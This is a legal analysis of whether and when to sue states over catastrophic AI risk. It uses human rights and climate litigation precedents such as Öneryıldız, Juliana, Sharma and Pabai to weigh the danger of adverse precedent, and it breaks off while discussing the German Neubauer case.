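# When to take AI risk to court: timing and the danger of adverse precedent

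## Suing a state over AI risk: the claim and its climate model

Strategic litigation is the use of a court case to change law or policy for more than the parties involved. Climate campaigners have relied on it for more than fifteen years. They lost most of their early cases, but from 2015 they began to persuade courts, first in the Netherlands and later elsewhere, that a government breaches its legal duties if it does too little about greenhouse gases. Some lawyers now think the same kind of claim could apply to catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, the danger that very capable AI systems cause death on a large scale through misuse or because their developers lose control of them.

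Suing a state over AI risk can hurt later claimants as well as those who bring the case. Courts tend to follow earlier rulings, so a loss can set an adverse precedent, which makes similar claims harder to win. The size of this risk depends on what the claimants argue and which part of their argument a judge might reject.

### What the claimant would allege

In a rights-based suit, the claimant argues that a state has breached human or constitutional rights, here by failing to protect people from a danger. The claimant alleges that the government knows, or ought to know, that private developers' work seriously endangers life, that it has the power to reduce the danger, and that it has not taken the measures one could reasonably expect. The claimant need not show that the government built or used a dangerous AI system. Lawyers call this duty to act to protect a right a positive obligation,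 as distinct from the duty not to violate the right.

In Europe the main legal basis is Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The fallback is Article 8, which covers private and family life and the home. In *Brincat v. Malta* (2014), for example, the judges assessed the complaints of workers exposed to asbestos under Article 8 because they had not developed a life-threatening condition, according to the court registry's guide to environmental cases (European Court of Human Rights, 2025). A claimant in an AI case who cannot show a threat to life would presumably also rely on Article 8.

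The nearest equivalent outside Europe is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, said in General Comment 36 (2019) that states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies.

### The duty over dangerous activities

The leading European judgment on this duty concerns a methane explosion on 28 April 1993 at a municipal rubbish tip in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul. The landslide that followed buried slum houses below the tip. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of the applicant, Mr Öneryıldız. Two years earlier, experts had warned a district court that the tip had no means of preventing such an explosion. The city council did not install any, and it resisted a recommendation from the Prime Minister's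 Environment Office to bring the site up to standard. It later opposed a mayor's attempt to have the courts close the tip temporarily.

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* (2004), the Grand Chamber, the Court's most senior formation, held Turkey in breach of Article 2. From that judgment and the cases that followed it, a claimant has five things to establish:

1. The activity can endanger life. The duty covers any activity, public or private, and applies all the more to industrial activities that are dangerous by their nature.
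2. The risk is serious, and "real and immediate". A death is unnecessary if the activity has plainly exposed the applicant to a risk to life.
3. The authorities knew of the risk or ought to have known. The experts' report all but settled this point against Turkey.
4. The state had no adequate framework of rules, or did not apply the one it had. The rules must cover licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision. They must also oblige those involved to take practical protective measures, keep the public informed, and include a procedure for finding faults.
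5. The state left undone some practical measure that lay within its powers and would not have imposed an impossible or disproportionate burden. In Ümraniye that measure was a gas-extraction system.

A state also has a duty to investigate after a disaster and, where the findings justify it, to punish. Turkey breached this duty too, because the two mayors responsible received suspended fines worth about €9.70.

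Private ownership of the companies developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) does not bar a claim under these headings. It does weaken the comparison with the Turkish case, where the judges gave weight to the authorities having set up and authorised the tip themselves. The more recent *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025) narrows that gap. It concerned decades of illegal dumping and burning of waste on private land in Campania, and the European Court of Human Rights applied Article 2 even though the activity took place outside any legal framework. The Court also did not require the applicants to prove a link between a particular pollutant and a particular illness. The comparison with AI risk is still limited, because the waste was already in the ground and the applicants had lived near it for years.

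Immediacy is therefore much harder for an AI claimant to establish. The Court looks for physical and temporal closeness between the threat and the person, and a catastrophe that may or may not follow from some future model is not obviously close in either way. The fifth element is also difficult. A gas-extraction system was cheap and familiar, and Turkish regulations already called for one. An AI claimant would have to name the missing measure, such as compulsory testing before release or a licensing scheme. The state would reply that it has a wide margin of appreciation, the Court's term for the latitude it leaves governments in choosing their means. A state with no frontier developer on its territory would add that it can do little about the danger, and the Court does consider how far a risk can be mitigated.

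### The argument from precaution

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), by three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, is the fullest attempt to overcome the problem of immediacy. It argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to guard against the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about whether the risk is real. The argument has several steps, and a court could reject any of them.

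They start with the state of the science and place extinction by AI among the threats whose existence scientists dispute. For other activities, scientists either agree that a risk exists or accept that one is possible but cannot say how likely it is. International law addresses disputed threats through the precautionary principle. Under the version that states adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

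The Rio text is about the environment. To extend its principle further, Druzin and colleagues cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, and European Union case law that applies precaution to public health. From these they infer a general principle of international law.

They then have to show that precaution obliges a state to act, though many lawyers think it only excuses a state that chooses to. They rely on the mandatory wording of the Rio Declaration and on a 2011 advisory opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. (An advisory opinion is an international court's answer to a legal question from an authorised body, with no defendant and no binding order.) The chamber linked precaution to a state's ordinary duty of due diligence and applied it wherever there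 are "plausible indications of potential risks". The three authors would like to go further and make developers prove their products are safe before selling them, but they concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support.

The usual objection is cost. John McGinnis, whom they answer at some length, argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial while its existential dangers are speculative, so regulation aimed at those dangers should wait until regulators know more. They reply to McGinnis that a measure is cost-effective if it achieves a given goal at the lowest cost, whether or not the goal is worth that cost. They add that Cass Sunstein, whose criticism of precaution McGinnis draws on, makes an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a fair answer to the claim that precaution is irrational here, but a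 judge would still not know how much regulation is enough.

Druzin and colleagues turn last to human rights law, partly because there are tribunals that can hear the complaint. Companies owe no direct duties under international human rights law as it stands, so the argument has to rest on the state's positive obligation to protect life. Druzin and colleagues read that obligation as covering grave but uncertain threats, citing General Comment 36, the European cases on dangerous activities, and a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. On that reading, states must keep assessing the risk and set up a framework of licensing and supervision. They leave the content of the rules to others, but a litigant would have to specify it.

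### Where the argument is weakest

The argument is most open to attack where it extends the precautionary principle beyond the environment. The article's own footnotes cite doubts about this step. Arie Trouwborst, a specialist on the principle, wrote in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Appellate Body observed in 1998 that the principle had yet to be authoritatively formulated outside environmental law, and a WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as general or customary law.

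The human rights sources have the same limit. General Comment 36 endorses a precautionary approach in its passage on environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. The Inter-American Court was referring to environmental damage. *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European judgment that invokes the principle most openly, arose from a gold-processing plant that had already spilled cyanide, and the European Court decided it under Article 8.

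Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), a complaint by Torres Strait islanders about rising seas, to show that the Human Rights Committee will consider threats to life ten to fifteen years away. The Committee did consider them, but its majority found no breach of the right to life, reasoning that such a period left Australia time to protect the islanders. It upheld the complaint on other rights. The decision is less helpful to an AI claim than it looks, because a government defending the claim would quote the majority's reasoning about time.

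A claimant might not need the general principle. In *Öneryıldız* the duty to regulate follows from the dangerous character of the activity, and the reasoning on that point does not rely on precaution. The claimant would then have to show that frontier AI development is a dangerous activity and that the government knows it. Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister of the United Kingdom, provided useful evidence of knowledge when he told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Danger would be harder to show. The activities that the European Court of Human Rights has accepted as hazardous include nuclear tests, asbestos at work, a badly managed reservoir and the secret production of rocket fuel, and in each case the hazard had reached identifiable people before the case began. The court added climate change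 to the category in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), but it had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's findings on heat deaths to consider. A suit about a narrow and well-documented danger therefore seems likely to fare better than one that asks a court to rule on extinction.

### Suits against companies

Most litigation over catastrophic AI risk is against AI companies rather than states. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a California court for an order against five AI companies. A state can also be the claimant. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing its product without safety guardrails approved by a third party. In Scientific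 American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident describes a federal suit to keep the company's products out of that state.

A claim against a company depends on what the company has done and whether a statute or tort law forbids it. If the claimant wins, the order binds only that company, and its competitors may carry on. A rights-based suit against a state depends on what its government has failed to do. Victory could lead to rules for every developer within the state's reach, but a judge must first tell the government to regulate, and many judges regard that as the business of elected politicians. The state can also plead a margin of appreciation, which a company cannot.

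### The preliminary tests, and the climate record

Before a court considers whether a government has done enough, it decides whether it should hear the case. Standing is the legal right to bring a claim, and a person or group usually has it only if they have suffered, or are about to suffer, harm beyond that suffered by the general public. The European Court of Human Rights has its own version, victim status, which requires that the measure or omission affect the applicant personally. Justiciability concerns whether a matter is for the courts or for government and parliament to decide. Admissibility is the international courts' term for all the conditions a case must meet to be heard, including victim status and the exhaustion of domestic remedies, the rule that applicants must try their national courts first.

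Precedent is the effect of a decided case on later ones. In some legal systems, lower courts must follow the rulings of higher courts, while in others, and in most international courts, earlier judgments are persuasive but not strictly binding. The effect of a defeat on later claimants depends heavily on the ground of dismissal, the legal reason the claim failed.

The table gives the ground for each leading climate case. The first two were against companies and failed because of displacement, the rule that a statute on a subject removes judge-made claims about it.

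| Year | Case | Court | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* | US Supreme Court | Lost | The Clean Air Act had displaced federal judge-made claims to cut emissions |
| 2012 | *Kivalina v. ExxonMobil* | US Court of Appeals, Ninth Circuit | Lost | The same rule barred claims for damages |
| 2014 | *Alec L. v. McCarthy* | US Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit | Lost | The public trust doctrine the claimants relied on was not federal law |
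| 2015 | *Urgenda v. Netherlands* | Hague District Court | Won | The state's duty of care required a cut of at least 25% by 2020, from 1990 levels |
| 2019 | *Urgenda v. Netherlands* | Dutch Supreme Court | Won | Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention required the same cut |
| 2020 | *Juliana v. United States* | US Court of Appeals, Ninth Circuit | Lost | No standing, because a court could not order the remedy |
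| 2020 | *Friends of the Irish Environment v. Ireland* | Irish Supreme Court | Won in part | The national plan was too vague for the climate statute; the group had no standing on rights |
| 2021 | *Carvalho v. Parliament and Council* | Court of Justice of the EU | Lost | EU climate law did not concern the applicants individually |
| 2021 | *Neubauer v. Germany* | German Federal Constitutional Court | Won in part | The statute put off too much of the burden until after 2030 |
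| 2024 | *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* | European Court of Human Rights | Won in part | Gaps in Swiss climate rules breached Article 8; the individual applicants lacked victim status |
| 2024 | *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* | European Court of Human Rights | Lost | No jurisdiction over 32 of the states; domestic remedies untried in Portugal |
| 2024 | *Held v. Montana* | Montana Supreme Court | Won | The state constitution's right to a healthful environment covers the climate |
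| 2025 | *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* | International Court of Justice | Advisory opinion | States have binding duties to protect the climate system |
| 2025 | *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* | European Court of Human Rights | Lost | Norway could assess the climate effects of oil fields at a later stage of licensing |
| 2026 | *Greenpeace Netherlands v. Netherlands* | Hague District Court | Won | The state protected residents of Bonaire less well than those of the European Netherlands |

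Of the seven outright defeats, only the Norwegian one came after a court had examined whether the state's conduct met a human rights standard. The other six failed on displacement, standing or jurisdiction, or because the claimants had relied on the wrong body of law. Courts have therefore seldom found that a government was doing enough about climate change.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have received a claim that a state breached its duties by failing to guard against catastrophic AI risk, so there is no precedent on the exact point, adverse or favourable. The first judges to hear such a claim would have to reason from cases about rubbish tips, asbestos and climate change, and the legal ground they chose would matter to later claimants at least as much as the result.

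## What a lost case leaves behind

A judge who dismissed the first AI claim against a state would shut out some later claimants completely and leave others free to try again, depending on the ground of dismissal and the court's place in its legal system.

### How far a ruling reaches

A losing claimant usually cannot sue the same defendant again over the same matter, a rule lawyers call finality, or *res judicata*. The rule has full force only after a decision on the merits. If a judge dismissed the claim because the claimant chose the wrong court or lacked standing, the claimant can generally sue again after fixing the problem. Most legal systems also allow a new claim about what the defendant does after the judgment. For example, if a government let developers release more capable systems the following year, that would arguably be new conduct.

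A final judgment can also bind people who took no part in the case. In an Australian class action, the judge's answers to the group's common questions bind every member who has not opted out. The two men who brought *Pabai v Commonwealth*, a climate case discussed below, sued on behalf of all Torres Strait Islanders, so if their defeat stands, it binds the whole community. Someone who sued over AI on behalf of everyone in the country would risk everyone's claim.

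Precedent affects people with no link to the original parties. In common-law countries such as the United States, Australia and England, the legal reasoning behind a higher court's decision binds lower courts, but only those in the same hierarchy. A trial judge's ruling binds no other judge, though colleagues tend to follow it. If a claimant wins at trial, the government will probably appeal, and if it succeeds, the new ruling binds every trial judge below the appeal court. A claimant who loses at trial and does not appeal does less harm.

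Civil-law systems such as the Dutch one generally treat earlier judgments as persuasive only, though rulings of the German Federal Constitutional Court are binding. Even where precedent is not binding, lower courts seldom depart from a supreme court's settled case law, because they expect to be reversed if they do.

Similarly, the European Court of Human Rights can depart from its earlier judgments but will not do so without good reason. Transgender applicants who wanted the United Kingdom to recognise their gender lost before the Court in 1986, 1990 and 1998, then won in 2002 in *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom*. A defeat also affects cases in other countries, since courts in the 46 member states generally follow the Court's reading of the Convention.

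A ruling can persuade courts in other countries but does not bind them. Simpson Grierson (2022), a New Zealand law firm, noted that an Australian climate defeat closely resembled *Smith v Fonterra*, in which New Zealand's Court of Appeal had thrown out a claim against large emitters. The New Zealand Supreme Court revived that claim in 2024, and Australian claimants now cite its decision in their own courts. Governments can cite foreign rulings just as easily. The first judgment on catastrophic AI risk would be the only one on the subject, so lawyers in many countries would probably cite it.

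### Ranking the grounds of dismissal

The list below ranks the grounds for losing a case from least to most harmful to later claimants. The ranking describes typical cases, and the wording of a particular judgment could move a ground up or down. Displacement by statute is not ranked because it depends on what legislators have done.

1. The claimant's own case had a defect. Perhaps the claimant missed a deadline, brought too little evidence or, like the applicants in *Duarte Agostinho*, skipped the national courts. A better-prepared claimant can still argue everything, and the main cost of the defeat is time and money.

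2. The state has done enough. For the claimant who loses this way, the defeat is as final as any. For later claimants it is fairly mild, because the court has accepted that the state has a duty and that judges can enforce it. The finding covers the state's measures at one date, against the danger as people then understood it. A serious accident, a more capable system or the repeal of a safety law would give the next claimant a new case. The exception is a judgment that allows the state so much latitude that hardly any policy could breach the duty.

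3. Nobody in the claimant's position has standing. The EU's Court of Justice took this view of the families in *Carvalho*. The state's conduct goes unexamined. A later claimant can look for an association with its own right to sue, or for a court with looser rules. New facts help if they single somebody out, as an actual injury would.

4. The matter is not one for courts. No claimant can cure this objection, and worse harm does not remove it either, because the judge objects to deciding that kind of question at all. Later claimants need a legal standard that did not exist before, such as a statute or treaty obligation that a court can apply. Alternatively, they can aim at something smaller, for example one official's decision under one statutory power.

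5. The right does not cover this danger. Such a ruling fixes the meaning of the right for every claimant in that legal system, however good their evidence. The US Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) shows how long the effect can last. County social workers had received repeated reports that a man was beating his small son, and they left the boy with him. The father then beat the child so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process does not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence. After 37 years, the ruling still blocks most federal constitutional claims that resemble the European positive obligation. Later claimants have to fit themselves into an exception, rely on some other law, or persuade the Supreme Court to overrule itself.

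The label a court gives its reason for dismissing a case can mislead. American federal courts treat their power to remedy a harm as part of standing, so a dismissal for lack of standing may in substance hold that the matter is not for courts to decide, as happened in the best-known American climate case.

### From *Juliana* to *Lighthiser*

In August 2015, twenty-one young people sued the US government in federal court in Oregon. They argued that the government's decades of support for fossil fuels violated a constitutional right to a climate system capable of sustaining human life. They asked the court to order a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions.

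The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, dismissed *Juliana v. United States* in January 2020 by two votes to one, but much of the ruling favoured the claimants. The majority accepted that at least some of them had suffered injuries of their own and had enough evidence of causation to go to trial. It assumed, without deciding, that the constitutional right they claimed existed. The claim failed because the majority thought no court could order the remedy. Judges would have had to supervise national energy policy for many years, with no legal standard for judging whether the government's plan was good enough. Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting, compared the government to one that shuts down the country's only defences while an asteroid approaches.

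The claimants then narrowed their case to a request for a declaration that the government had acted unconstitutionally, and the trial judge let them continue. In May 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered her to dismiss the case because its 2020 ruling had not allowed a new version. The Supreme Court declined to intervene in March 2025, ending the case after almost ten years without a trial.

Two months later Our Children's Trust, the non-profit law firm behind *Juliana*, filed *Lighthiser v. Trump* for 22 young people in Montana. It had redesigned the claim to meet the objection about remedy. *Juliana* had challenged decades of policy, while the new case challenged three executive orders from the start of President Trump's second term, according to Inside Climate News' *Appeals Court Affirms Dismissal of Youth Climate Case Against Trump*. The claimants asked the court to declare the orders unconstitutional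 and stop the administration from carrying them out.

Montana is also in the Ninth Circuit, and the trial judge in *Lighthiser v. Trump* treated *Juliana* as binding. He heard two days of testimony in September 2025 and dismissed the case on 15 October, according to a timeline in University College Cork's *Lighthiser v. Trump*. Stopping the challenged orders would have required him to oversee many federal agencies, which he thought he had no power to do. Public Justice's *Lighthiser v. Trump*, an account from the claimants' side, reports that he dismissed the case after finding that the government's actions had created a "children's health emergency".

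The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 2 June 2026. The three judges, appointed by Presidents Obama, Biden and Trump, were "not persuaded" that the remedy differed much from the one in *Juliana*. *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), an Environmental Law Reporter digest, quotes their concern that a court would have to decide whether "an untold number" of government actions implemented the orders. They also relied on *Juliana* to reject the argument that a declaration alone would help the claimants.

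*Juliana* was only part of the reason for this defeat. The panel also ruled against the claimants on causation, finding that they could "only speculate" that the orders caused the agency actions they feared, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Defeats Youth in Climate Change Suit on Energy Policy* (2026). *Juliana* itself applied Supreme Court rulings on standing, and a court without *Juliana* as precedent might well have applied them the same way. On remedy, though, *Juliana* meant that the claimants had to prove their case was different, and narrowing it from fifty years of policy to three documents was not enough.

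The claimants can still challenge agency decisions one at a time. Our Children's Trust's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Dismisses the Case* (2026) describes this as a hardship because the harm grows while the separate cases proceed. The panel marked its opinion "unpublished", so under the Ninth Circuit's rules it does not bind later panels, although *Juliana* still does. In June the claimants' lawyers said they were considering all their legal options. As of early December 2026, no later ruling appears to have changed the dismissal.

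Neither defeat affected state law. Some of the *Lighthiser* plaintiffs had already won *Held v. Montana* in state court under the Montana constitution, and federal rulings on the power of federal courts did not prevent that.

### From *Sharma* to *Pabai*

Australia has no national bill of rights, so its climate claimants have relied on negligence, the ordinary law of carelessness. They must show that the government owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused them harm.

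A group of teenagers initially won *Sharma and Others v Minister for the Environment*. Bromberg (2021) held that the federal environment minister owed a duty of care to everyone in Australia under 18 when deciding whether to approve a coal mine extension. The minister had to take reasonable care to avoid causing them injury or death through emissions from the coal.

The minister appealed to the Full Court, the appeal bench of the same court, and won unanimously in March 2022. The three judges had different reasons, according to the Federal Court of Australia's official summary of *Minister for the Environment v Sharma* (2022). Chief Justice Allsop thought that the duty would lead judges to reassess high public policy, and that it did not fit the statute under which the minister acted. Justice Wheelahan agreed that the statute provided no basis for a duty, saw no workable standard of care,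 and doubted that approving one mine would foreseeably injure anyone in the legal sense. Justice Beach relied on the distance between the approval and the harm, and on the unlimited liability a duty would create. He rejected the minister's other arguments.

When judges agree on a result but not on their reasons, it is unclear how far the precedent reaches. All three judges here agreed only that this minister owed no such duty under this statute. *Is Climate Change Justiciable?* (2022), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, finds that two of them, Allsop and Wheelahan, also considered courts the wrong place to resolve the many considerations behind climate policy. But it adds that Wheelahan based his conclusion mainly on the statute's wording and context. The law firm Simpson Grierson thought at the time that the focus on one statute left room for a duty in other settings.

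*Pabai* tested how much room that left. Pabai Pabai and Guy Paul Kabai, elders from Boigu and Saibai, two low islands close to Papua New Guinea, argued that Australia had negligently set its emissions targets too low to protect Torres Strait Islanders. They filed the case on 26 October 2021, according to the Federal Court of Australia's public file, *Pabai Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026). At that point the latest ruling on the subject was the teenagers' victory. The reversal came less than five months later, long before the trial, and the two men could not have prevented it.

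They lost in July 2025. In his summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2025), Justice Michael Wigney gave four reasons for rejecting the main claim:

- Emissions targets are matters of high or core government policy, on which the law of negligence imposes no duty.
- Even if there were a duty, a reasonable government could weigh economic, social and political considerations as well as the science.
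- The extra warming attributable to Australia's low targets was almost too small to measure, so the claimants had not proved that it materially contributed to their harm.
- Australian law does not compensate the loss of *Ailan Kastom*, the islanders' body of customs and beliefs.

A more modest claim, that federal money for seawalls was delayed and insufficient, also failed on policy grounds. Wigney held that decisions about budgets and about which level of government should pay are core policy too. The claimants have not challenged that conclusion on appeal.

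On the first point, Wigney described himself as "clearly bound" by decisions of appellate courts, including *Sharma*. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Respondent's Submissions* (2026), the government's written argument in the current appeal, trace his reasoning paragraph by paragraph. He also relied on *Graham Barclay Oysters v Ryan* (2002), in which Australia's highest court, the High Court, refused to hold a state government liable to people who had caught hepatitis A from oysters. That judgment would have bound him even without *Sharma*. He used *Sharma* to support his conclusion and to justify deciding the policy question before determining whether the government had breached a duty.

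The claimants in *Pabai* had relied on Justice Beach's reasons in *Sharma*, the only ones that helped them. Justice Wigney set those reasons aside because *Sharma* concerned a specific statutory power and *Pabai* did not. On appeal, the claimants use the same difference to contest the other two judges' reasons. Their lawyers' *Appellants' Reply* (Phi Finney McDonald, 2026) argues that Allsop and Wheelahan were construing one statute about mine approvals, so their reasoning does not govern a case about national targets. The government answers that the two judges were ruling on climate policy itself.

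*Sharma* therefore constrained the judge, but probably did not decide the case. Without it, he would still have faced the High Court's rulings on policy, and he had other reasons for finding no duty. According to Phi Finney McDonald's *Notice of appeal* (2025), he held that the government's limited control over the risk "effectively compels" that result. His findings on causation and cultural loss also counted against the claimants. *Sharma* mainly prevented them from presenting the policy question as new in a climate case.

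The Full Court heard the appeal over four days from 28 July 2026. The Australian Climate Case's *Stand with Uncle Paul and Uncle Pabai*, a campaign page updated on 2 December, still describes the appeal as under way. For now, other trial judges can disagree with Wigney. If the Full Court upholds his reasoning on policy, they will have to follow it in any later case about national targets, and the argument that *Sharma* depended on one statute will be of little use to them.

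### Can later claimants escape?

Courts distinguish earlier cases by finding a difference that makes the precedent inapplicable. They also narrow precedents and sometimes overrule them. A claimant could therefore reasonably argue that an early defeat is less dangerous than it looks.

The two chains give limited support to that view. Skilled lawyers designed *Lighthiser* to differ from *Juliana* and argued that *Pabai* differed from *Sharma*, but both attempts have so far failed. The claimants who got past an earlier defeat did so by relying on different law, as in *Held*, or by reaching a higher court, as in *Smith v Fonterra*. An Australian case may be another example of relying on different law. Bulling (2026) reports in *High Court rules on climate change (and it's a win!)* that a community group won a High Court case in October 2026 against the coal company MACH Energy over approval of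 a mine. The dispute was about planning law, so the group did not have to establish a duty of care.

Courts are slow to overrule precedents. The transgender applicants at Strasbourg won only sixteen years after their first defeat, and *DeShaney* has stood for more than twice as long. Such a delay may be tolerable for a cause that will matter just as much in a generation, but a claimant who fears systems that developers could build within a few years cannot plan on a bad precedent being overruled in time.

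The better argument for losing cases is that they can leave behind useful findings of fact. In *Pabai*, Wigney found that the government had paid "scant if any regard" to the best available science when it set its targets in 2015, 2020 and 2021. He also accepted that climate change was ravaging the islands. In *Sharma*, the appeal judges unanimously upheld the trial judge's findings about the dangers of climate change, but overturned the duty he had based on them. Campaigners have made good use of such findings, and other claimants' lawyers can study the expert reports from *Pabai*, which the court has published.

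These findings carry less legal weight than they seem to. Under Australia's Evidence Act, a party generally cannot use a finding from one case to prove the same fact in another, so the next claimant must call the experts again. The findings in *Sharma* were also unusually easy to obtain, because the minister's lawyers called no opposing evidence and did not cross-examine any of the claimants' witnesses. A government defending an AI claim would have plenty of experts to call. A judge might then find the risk of catastrophe speculative, and other governments would quote that finding as readily as campaigners quote Wigney's.

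### Where an AI claim would probably fail

In the United States, the most damaging grounds for losing a case are also the most likely. *DeShaney* is an obstacle to any argument that the Constitution obliges the federal government to protect people from private AI developers. One way around it is the exception that the *Lighthiser* claimants invoked, for dangers that the state itself has created. A claimant in an AI case could invoke the same exception against a government order that encouraged risky development, but would then face *Juliana* on the question of remedy. *Juliana* is binding in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. A claimant could sue in Washington, D.C., where *Juliana* is only persuasive, but *DeShaney* binds every federal court.

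In Australia the obstacle would be core policy. The claimants in *Pabai* had a temperature goal in a treaty, published carbon budgets and three recognised methods for dividing those budgets between countries. Wigney accepted expert evidence that the 2015 and 2022 targets exceeded Australia's share under even the most generous method. He still found no criterion for weighing the science against the other matters a government must consider. An AI claimant has no comparable set of numbers. A claimant who argued that the government should have introduced a licensing statute would in effect be complaining that parliament had not legislated. In its *Pabai* submissions, the government treated making legislation as the clearest example of core policy.

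European courts have been more willing to review climate policy, so a state there would probably focus its objections on the claimant and the danger. Catastrophic AI risk threatens everybody, which makes it hard for one person to show a special stake. If the judges concluded only that this claimant was not personally affected, an injured person could still sue after an accident, but a ruling that no member of the public can complain of a danger common to all would mean that only a new category of claimant could have a case heard.

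The same is true of immediacy, where a small difference in wording would matter a great deal. A court might hold that the evidence before it does not establish a real and immediate risk, which is a defect in one claimant's case that better evidence would cure. Or it might hold that a danger whose existence scientists dispute can never be real and immediate. The right to life would then exclude catastrophic AI risk for as long as the dispute lasted, and stronger evidence would help the next claimant only if it ended the scientific disagreement.

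Claimants have some influence over how broad an adverse ruling is. If they rest their case on a general precautionary principle, as Druzin and colleagues recommend, the judges can hardly avoid ruling on the principle. If they claim instead that the government failed to assess one documented danger, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, the judges can reject the claim more easily, by holding that the assessment was adequate. That ruling would leave the duty to assess the danger intact, and the next claimant could test it against the next assessment. But a narrow claim does not guarantee a narrow ruling. The seawall claim in *Pabai* concerned a few specific grants of money, and Wigney still rejected it as a matter of core policy.

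## Did the early climate losses help the later wins?

Campaigners sometimes answer warnings about adverse precedent by saying that somebody has to lose first. The leading climate cases seem to support them, since most of the early ones were defeats and most of the victories came later. If the defeats helped bring about the later victories, a group that loses the first AI case could see its loss as helping later cases. Otherwise, the loss only makes it harder for whoever sues next.

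One difficulty with crediting the early losses is that claimants in the Netherlands, Pakistan and South Korea won without needing an earlier defeat in their own country. The three leading defeats before 2015 were all American and depended on American federal law, which no European judge had to consider. *Urgenda*, the first major victory, was decided in 2015 and was also the first case of its kind in the Netherlands. In the same year, a court in Lahore ruled for Asghar Leghari, a farmer who complained that Pakistan was not carrying out its own climate policy. According to *Climate change in the courtroom* (2025), the United Nations Environment Programme's survey of the field, South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled against the state on four complaints that it heard together, the earliest of them from 2020.

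A defeat may still have helped where a win followed a loss in the same legal system. Filing dates matter as much as judgment dates, because a claimant can apply the lessons of a defeat only in a claim filed or changed after it.

### Ireland: the same claim before a higher court

Friends of the Irish Environment, a charity, challenged the Irish government's 2017 National Mitigation Plan. It argued that the plan did not meet the country's 2015 climate statute and breached rights under the Irish constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. The High Court dismissed the case in September 2019. The judge allowed the charity to argue about rights, and he accepted for the purposes of the case that the constitution protects "an environment consistent with human dignity". But he found no breach, and he thought the statute left the government considerable discretion.

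The Supreme Court took the appeal directly, bypassing the Court of Appeal. Seven judges heard it, which *When is a Plan Not a Plan?* (Kennedy, O’Rourke and Roddy-Mullineaux) treats as a mark of its importance. In July 2020 they unanimously quashed the plan because it fell "well short of the level of specificity required" by the statute (quoted in PILA, *Irish Supreme Court quashes Government’s climate action plan*, 2020). They also gave "significant weight" to the Climate Change Advisory Council, an official body that had criticised the state's lack of progress (Green News, *Last week’s Climate Case ruling, explained*).

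The charity won in a different court ten months later, with an argument it had already made against the same plan, under the same statute and on the same evidence. It had to lose in the High Court to reach judges who read the statute differently, but the High Court's reasoning did not help it.

Although the claimants won the case, they lost on rights. The Supreme Court held that the charity, as a company, had no standing to rely on personal rights, and it declined to recognise the environmental right that the High Court had accepted for argument's sake. This left the claimants with a worse precedent on rights than the one they had appealed against. McIntyre, in *The Irish Supreme Court Judgment in Climate Case Ireland*, welcomed the enforcement of the statute but thought the decision had done much to undermine an emerging constitutional right. A rights-based suit over AI would more closely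 resemble the failed part of the Irish case, unless the claimants had a statute with a similar planning duty.

The win also did not lead directly to another. The charity sued again over the Climate Action Plan 2023, but in February 2025 the High Court found too little evidence that the plan was inconsistent with Ireland's carbon budget. UNEP recorded that decision as under appeal in mid-2025.

### Germany and the EU: two results a day apart

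In October 2018 Greenpeace and three families of organic farmers sued the German government in Berlin to make it meet its target of cutting emissions by 40% between 1990 and 2020, which it was about to miss. The Administrative Court ruled the claim inadmissible on 31 October 2019. The target came from a cabinet programme, which the judges treated as a statement of political intent that gave nobody enforceable rights. They accepted that the constitution obliges the state to protect people from climate change. But they left the government wide latitude over how to do so, and they did not think a policy likely to cut emissions by about 32% was inadequate enough to breach that duty.

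The families did not appeal. Within weeks the German parliament passed a climate statute that set emission limits up to 2030, and early in 2020 a group of young people, some of them from the farming families, challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court. Roda Verheyen, the Hamburg lawyer who had represented the farmers, also represented the young people. They partly won the case, *Neubauer*, in March 2021.

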